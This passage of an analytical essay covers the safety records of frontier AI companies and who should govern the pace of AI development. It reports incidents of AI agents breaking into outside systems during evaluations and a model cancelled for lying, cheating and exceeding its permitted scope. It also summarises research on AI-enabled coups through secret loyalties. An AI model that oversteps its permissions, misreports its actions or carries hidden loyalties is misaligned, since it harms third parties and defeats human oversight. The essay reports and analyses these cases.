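To keep the old promise, Anthropic might therefore have had to stop training until it built defences that RAND thought would need the government's help, and it would probably have lost its place among the leading developers. It may also have been close to having to decide whether to stop. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. By its own account, though, when it withdrew the promise it had not yet had to choose between pausing alone and letting careless rivals set the pace.

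### What is left of the promise

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
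- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither commitment applies when a careless rival is a month or two behind. That is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most, and when the old promise would have distinguished it from other developers. Leads are so short that Anthropic may never have the "clear evidence" that the first commitment requires.

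People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. The employee concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". In a comment on the LessWrong version, a critic replies that Anthropic staff had said exactly this more than a dozen times and had urged the critic to hold the company to it.

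The employee is right about the text. But others can rely on a promise to stop only if it holds when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic's staff had apparently told them this one would. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

The new version does make Anthropic more open. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in some circumstances outside experts must review it. According to Mowshowitz, by October METR had questioned the method behind one of these reports but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress, though it says the goals are "not hard commitments".

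### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its Preparedness Framework if a rival was less careful. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met these conditions.

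An earlier promise by OpenAI is easier to judge because it included a number. In July 2023 the company set up a team to work on aligning superintelligence and promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, to be used over four years. Keeping that promise would have left less computing power for training and running products. By May 2024 both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. People familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received anything close to its share.

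Google DeepMind promised less to begin with. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said it might not adopt them unless others adopted similar ones. A month later Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, and published a first, short safety report about three weeks after that. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking the promises it had made at the Seoul summit, but Google said it was keeping them.

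By July 2026 all three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to the reviewers quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### Models they held back

Companies have also accepted losses that no policy required. The best example at Anthropic is Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports an exchange in which Amodei said that Anthropic first had models of this class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He thinks the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

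Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, letting about 40 large technology firms use it to find and fix their own vulnerabilities. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* reports that members of a private online forum gained access through a system meant for Anthropic's contractors. The defenders' head start was also fairly short. In October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software.

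Four months is a long time in this industry, since AI time horizons would slightly more than double in that period at the pace METR measured in November. But some of that time would have gone into testing and preparing the model anyway, so the true delay was shorter. Delaying a release also loses sales but doesn't necessarily slow research, because the company can still use the model internally.

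In September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. The same improvement made its faults more dangerous. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its permitted scope and whether it reported its actions honestly (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

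OpenAI lost less by scrapping Astra 6.1 than it might seem. It had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and brought out GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited about a month for an upgrade. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. Still, OpenAI could easily have released the model and patched it later. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives the company a fair bit of credit, especially because it had recently paused development of other models over similar concerns. Those pauses are rarer than delayed releases and more relevant to a race, since they interrupt the work that makes AI more capable.

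In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. This shows that Anthropic will hold a position under heavy pressure, although the dispute was about how a customer could use its models, and giving in would not have helped it catch a rival.

### Agents that got out of tests

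Anthropic's Claude models, like OpenAI's agents, have attacked real systems during tests. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the internet on three occasions and broken into the systems of three organisations. According to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026), one model got into a live database, another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

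Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs going back to April and found three intrusions, or about one in every 47,000 runs (Defense One, 2026). The low rate is less reassuring than it sounds because neither Anthropic nor the three organisations had noticed anything at the time, GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports. Anthropic might not have reviewed the runs without OpenAI's disclosure.

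Anthropic published what it found and urged other companies to check their own records. It then played the incidents down in a letter to Congress, blaming a misconfigured test and saying they were not evidence of "misaligned goals". It later backed away from that letter. In October it disclosed further incidents in which its agents had meddled with government websites during testing (Moon (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*).

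A misconfiguration can explain how a model reached the internet, but not why it then attacked a stranger's computers, which is the part that matters for alignment. A company with a product to sell has an obvious reason to prefer misconfiguration as the explanation.

### Lobbying

Safety-minded companies say their position gives them influence over lawmakers, so their lobbying is part of their record. In 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI and Google opposed it, while Anthropic asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of these changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

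The next year California passed a milder law, SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role and argued for a stronger version, at a time when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous. A few months earlier, OpenAI had asked the White House to shield developers from state laws.

Anthropic has changed its position on whether federal law should override state AI laws. In June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed an attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. But Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in 2026, would have overridden many state laws. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, thought the bill would also have made it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous model. After weeks of criticism, Amodei wrote in November that a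 federal law should mainly set minimum standards and that states should be free to go further in most areas. The final position is a good one, but Anthropic adopted it after an unplanned leak.

### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, publishes a regular AI Safety Index. A panel of academics and governance experts grades each company using public documents and the company's survey answers. In the December 2025 edition, the panel gave all eight companies a D or an F for existential safety, according to Fortune (2025). Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said companies were chasing superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely.

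The summer 2026 AI Safety Index grades nine companies. Its six categories are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*). Anthropic came first with a C+ and a score of 2.66. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed (eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026)).

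The ranking supports Anthropic's claim to be more careful than its rivals, but its lead over OpenAI is less than half a letter grade, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI ahead on risk assessment. xAI's result is a reason not to judge companies by their founders' motives for starting them. Musk signed the pause letter and has warned about AI for over a decade, yet xAI fell from fourth place to seventh.

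The index rewards companies for publishing documents, which is easier to observe than whether anyone follows them. eWeek notes that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs. The institute also wants superintelligence banned, so it might judge everyone trying to build it harshly, though that would not explain why it ranks some companies above others.

### Two lists of nine

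In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has made many mistakes, but that "our track record validates the overall strategy". As evidence, he cites his October reply to Calvin, who had listed nine ways Anthropic was falling short. Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a real commercial cost.

Besides the Mythos delay, the dispute with the military and the work on SB 53, Amodei's list includes strict biological safeguards, which rivals sometimes use as a selling point against Anthropic. It also includes refusing Chinese-controlled customers, supporting export controls, publishing an essay on policy, releasing long safety reports and giving 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that these actions involved substantial sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases.

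Calvin's list is mostly about speed. Anthropic has a team designing its own chips and has deals for $500 billion of computing power. It spends heavily on using AI to accelerate AI research, and Claude now leads 26% of its AI development tasks. Calvin also objects to the dropped commitment to pause, and to a separate compliance framework that has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. The other three items are a company comment that "you can't do safety from second place", the letter to Congress and the draft bill.

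Amodei replied that the chips, computing power and automated research were ordinary business that predated his call for pacing. He defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better.

Both lists can be accurate because they mostly cover different things. Amodei's nine decisions limited what Anthropic sold and to whom, or lost it money and political goodwill, but none stopped it from making its models more capable. The company's first measures of that kind, the 14-day wait and the six-week delay in training, came a month after the exchange, and Lifland expects them to gain very little time.

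A careful company is supposed to help either by leading by example or by building a lead and then using it to pause. Anthropic has a fairly good record of leading by example, having paid for safeguards and disclosures that other companies can copy. There is very little evidence that it would use a lead to pause, and its clearest written promise to do so is no longer in force.

Soares (So8res) is unsure whether it can be moral to build something that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely than the competition. He is sure that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it, including being frank with the public. In September the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he believed AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to whether Jacob Coxon had mainly been criticising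 Anthropic, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Amodei has elsewhere put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%.

Soares's criticism is fair about that interview. But over the whole autumn, Amodei did more than most executives to tell the public that AI was moving too fast, and he let Hubinger and others speak more bluntly than he did.

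### Better than rivals and good enough

Anthropic can be the most careful frontier company and still not be careful enough. Comparing it with xAI or Mistral can only settle whether it is the most careful. Whether it is careful enough depends on how much care superintelligence requires, which in turn depends on how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz, who thinks alignment is very hard, calls Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate" and doubts that leading others towards it is worth speeding up the race.

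A company that cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 10% does enormous good compared with a careless one, but it still exposes everyone to a risk that no regulator would accept from a power station.

The record also covers only the pressure companies have faced so far, which has mostly meant giving up weeks or months of sales. That pressure is likely to grow. Anthropic has now filed to sell shares to the public, so the next time it holds back a model like Mythos, it may have to explain the lost revenue to outside shareholders. If AI research becomes fully automated, a few months could give one company a permanent lead, and no company has yet had to choose between safety and an advantage that large.

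## Who should decide how fast to go: companies, governments or the public

A company might have no right to decide how much risk everyone else should run, even if it has a long record of safety and would give up a permanent lead for safety's sake. Good judgement does not by itself give anyone authority, and the philosopher David Estlund calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". For example, a passenger who flies better than the pilot still can't take over the controls.

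At the moment, companies mostly decide how fast to build advanced AI. The alternatives are a national government, an international body, or a world in which so many developers have powerful AI that none can dictate to the rest.

### Leaving it to the companies

Companies know the most about their own models and can change course in days. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, and warns against writing detailed rules too early. In Anthropic's experience, a company that gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements may well spend 95% of its effort on ones that turn out to matter very little, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. If those mistakes were written into law, Congress might take years to correct them.

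The same freedom let Anthropic drop its promise to pause. Executives also profit from going fast, which can lead them to act against what they know. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI had the expertise, but its executives didn't use it.

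A company that did control superintelligence might also become too powerful for anyone to restrain. Amodei compares such a company to the East India Company, which took on many of the powers of a state.

### How a small group could seize power

People who want to seize or keep power illegally have always needed soldiers to follow their orders and officials to run the country, and they fail if enough soldiers and officials refuse. AI could remove this check by doing those jobs. Amodei's example is a fully automated drone army that obeys unlawful orders that trained soldiers would probably object to.

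*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into models that governments and armies later adopt. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

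Executives' sole access to the strongest AI is a problem for anyone who wants a careful company to build up a lead, because the lead is what gives them that access. Plan C would make this worse, since the careful companies would keep their best AI to themselves until the last moment. Embedded evaluators could help by looking for secret loyalties and checking who inside the company can use the strongest models.

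### Governments

Governments can bind every company in their territory at once, and voters can remove a democratic government. No company's leadership has that kind of authority. The main danger of letting governments decide is that one could use AI to make itself impossible to remove.

As defences, Amodei proposes that courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, oversee autonomous weapons, and that governments be banned from using fully autonomous ones against their own people. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's. These proposals would need the support of the governments they restrict, and a government that planned to ignore the law could ignore these laws too.

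An administration with the power to block models could use it to punish companies it dislikes or protect its friends. This abuse is smaller but easier to imagine, since the US government has already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over military uses of Claude. Amodei therefore wants to limit the power to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and add safeguards against political favouritism.

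### An international body

An AI catastrophe would cross national borders, beyond any one government's authority, which is a good reason to want an international decision. But an international body can easily be deadlocked or unaccountable. The draft treaty's two-member council, for example, would leave most of the world's people without a seat and give a veto to a government that its own citizens cannot vote out.

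Amodei would start with a coalition of democracies. Its members would coordinate their safety rules, share AI chips freely and deny them to countries outside. Others could join once they met the coalition's standards, and each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. This would be easier to set up than a world authority, but it is partly a plan for winning the race. Amodei thinks a country three years behind one with powerful AI could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Countries outside the coalition might reasonably respond by speeding up their own AI development.

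Britain has proposed a looser agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced in November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek the compact.

### Spreading AI among many developers

Vitalik Buterin opposes a race by self-appointed good guys to build advanced AI, and he sympathizes with companies in China and elsewhere that publish their models' weights so that anyone can run them. He writes that people who expect AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution naturally want all of humanity to share it, because otherwise a few people in one country could decide who becomes a second-class citizen. He thinks many AI intellectuals in the San Francisco Bay Area now want a small group to build it first because they have moved from "large-coalition"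 to "small-coalition" thinking.

If many people have AI of similar strength, nobody can easily use it to dominate the others. But nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, and the least careful developer can endanger everyone. The danger depends on whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers. It may in software, where the same model can find a weakness and fix it. Amodei thinks attackers have a strong advantage in biology, so widely sharing a model that could design a pathogen would be much more dangerous.

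Spreading AI widely would also make it very hard to slow its development. Six companies can agree on a speed limit and inspectors can check it, but nobody could do the same with thousands of developers. Keeping AI in the hands of a few companies makes it practical to control the pace, but it also makes it easier for someone to seize power.

### Karpf's case against trusting Amodei

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, took up this question five days after Amodei called for slower development. Karpf thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes his own warnings. But he argues that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei says, a person with a fortune at stake should not decide how to handle it.

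Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down. It had just made a profit two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public on the basis of a possible $30 trillion market. Karpf thinks Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". OpenAI did postpone its own public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

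Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and the fines are enormous. Evaluators without that backing might be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. Karpf also expects evaluators to apply for jobs at Anthropic eventually if they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn. If they earn the same, the money comes from people with a stake in the company. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

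This is a strong argument for making evaluators compulsory and paying them independently, for example through a levy on all frontier companies, but a weaker one for having no evaluators, since the public would then know less. Taking power away from Anthropic alone would leave it with Altman and Musk, whom Karpf trusts even less than Amodei, so his argument best supports a law that binds all the companies.

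### Whether the rules protect the leaders

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Karpf accuses Amodei of supporting only regulation that would help Anthropic against its competitors, such as requiring every developer to do the tests and audits that Anthropic already does.

Rules like these can hurt small companies most, because a test costs about the same however much the company earns. If the required tests cost $20 million a year, they would take half the revenue of a company that brings in $40 million, but only 0.04% for one that brings in $50 billion. Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting small developers. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by members of both parties, set requirements that varied with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national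 rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Large companies can also benefit from rules that are too weak, especially if those rules replace stricter ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an earlier draft from June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

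One way to test for capture is to ask which company a rule would hurt. Compulsory audits would hardly hurt Anthropic, since it has already agreed to them. Tighter export controls would hurt its Chinese competitors. But Amodei now proposes a waiting period before a new model can help build its successors. That would hurt whichever company had the best model, which might well be Anthropic, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to hold back rivals.

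### The companies' calls for binding law

Karpf says that Amodei believes the industry should regulate itself, but this was inaccurate even at the time. Before his call for pacing, Amodei had already asked in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for AI regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Models above a certain amount of computing power would have to pass tests by a government agency or by private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or withdraw a model that failed. Amodei has since set out five principles for a law that would also cover training and internal use.

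Amodei says he did not ask sooner because nobody in 2023 or 2024 knew what form the dangers would take. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their tests and safety plans, hoping that what everyone learned would inform stricter laws later. He writes that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to companies or governments. He wants companies to have more internal checks like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

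OpenAI has asked for federal law too. In June it published a blueprint for writing recent and pending state AI laws into federal law, an approach it called "reverse federalism" (Khan, 2026, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

A company gives up little by asking for a law that Congress may never pass. A better test of its sincerity is how it responds when a strong bill comes to a vote, which has not happened yet. Still, a chief executive who has publicly said the government should have the power to block his company's models will find it awkward to oppose a bill that grants that power.

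### The White House Accord

The US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary promises. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. In June 2026 he signed a new order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *trump signs ai order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes or paraphrases most of the text. Under the accord, each company's internal controls must monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use. The controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking other systems.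 An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator each check whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives their reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The Accord says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

The Accord gives no one outside a company the power to stop a model. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the board can decide to go ahead. There is no penalty for breaking the Accord and no agency to enforce it. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

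The industry also largely wrote the Accord. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, then circulated a draft. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon came to the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the Accord a start. David Sacks seemed more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

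The original text had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company should have a team monitoring safety, an outside auditor and a published timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January, it should have minimum standards for those controls and should aim for its board committee to have met. The promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

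These deadlines came from a meeting between the companies and the White House's AI task force. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February, to advise on how the government should handle AI. It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on the risks that also covers how to control models and hold developers accountable (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

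### Why an agreement to slow down might be illegal

The Accord covers audits, which competitors can usually discuss without much legal risk. An agreement to slow down is riskier because American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Companies that jointly delay better products look a lot like a cartel, since their customers wait longer, and may pay more, when the companies stop competing to improve.

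Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 a society of engineers told the US Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because engineers who competed on price might design unsafe buildings. The Court replied that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress. AI companies that agreed to limit how fast they develop AI would be making a similar argument, though about a much greater danger.

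A company can legally slow down alone, and competitors can jointly ask the government for a law, but they risk breaking the law if they agree among themselves to slow down. Sacks's challenge to slow down without waiting for the government is therefore easier for one company to accept than for several together.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies talk about safety, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September, less than a week after both men and their rivals endorsed slower development, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers claimed that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement.

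The subscribers will probably need more than public statements, because courts generally want evidence that competitors reached an agreement, not just that they said similar things. But a signed pacing agreement would be that kind of evidence, so the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to advise against signing one.

An antitrust waiver would let the most powerful companies in the industry meet to discuss how much to compete, and they could use safety as an excuse to keep out rivals or raise prices. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that limited the pace of AI development would be safer, since companies could obey it without making agreements with each other.

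### Who could stop a model

In September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By early December, members of Congress had produced three more serious proposals, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026)) compares them.

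| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Schiff | Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Who could stop one | The commerce secretary, by blocking its release | The government, by withholding approval | The government, by blocking it as dangerous |
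| Binding federal safety standards | Yes | Yes, through licensing | No |
| Direct limits on the pace of AI | Yes | No | No |

All three proposals would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, but they differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, a company would have to wait for permission, so a slow or understaffed regulator would delay models. If the regulator had only the power to block models, companies could release them unless it acted in time.

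The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test a model both before the company used it internally and before release. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, set limits on how fast capabilities grow and require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The bill is also the only one with sponsors from both parties, although Maloy is its only Republican sponsor.

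The bill outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) is still a discussion draft two weeks after its sponsors released the outline. Most of it would take effect only 18 months after it became law. At the pace METR reported in November, AI time horizons would double five times in that period, making them 32 times as long. The commerce secretary's power to order emergency halts would take effect almost immediately, so one political appointee would hold most of the bill's power for the first 18 months.

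Adam Schiff, the senator behind the MONITOR Act, supports requiring independent monitors at every AI company because Congress left technology companies to regulate themselves and, he writes, "We failed on social media" (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff 2026). Hashim and colleagues say his licensing system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Companies may therefore already be waiting for the government's approval in practice, without a law setting out what they must prove or how they can appeal.

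Unlike the June draft, all three would leave stricter state laws in place, so a state such as California could still impose tougher rules if federal officials were too close to the industry. Companies might then have to satisfy several regulators, but the president would not be the only one deciding.

### What the public wants

Polls consistently find that most Americans want AI developed more slowly or more carefully, though the exact question matters. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. When Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Gallup's question covers privacy as well as catastrophe, so people could favor these rules without worrying about extinction.

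The Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults more directly about superhuman AI that autumn. Sixty-four percent thought nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the result is close to what other pollsters have found.

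According to Hashim and colleagues, a December 2026 poll by the publication Transformer found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown.

People are much less sure whom to trust. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. The survey predates the events of 2026, which may have changed many people's minds, but it suggests that Americans would not simply hand the decision from one to the other. An arrangement in which companies, regulators, states and outside evaluators can all check one another fits these answers better than putting any one of them in charge alone.

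Polls can't determine what speed is safe, and most respondents have never had to think about waiting periods or thresholds. All the respondents in these polls were also Americans, who make up about 4% of the people at risk. But whether a risk is worth taking is partly a question of values, on which AI researchers have no special authority.
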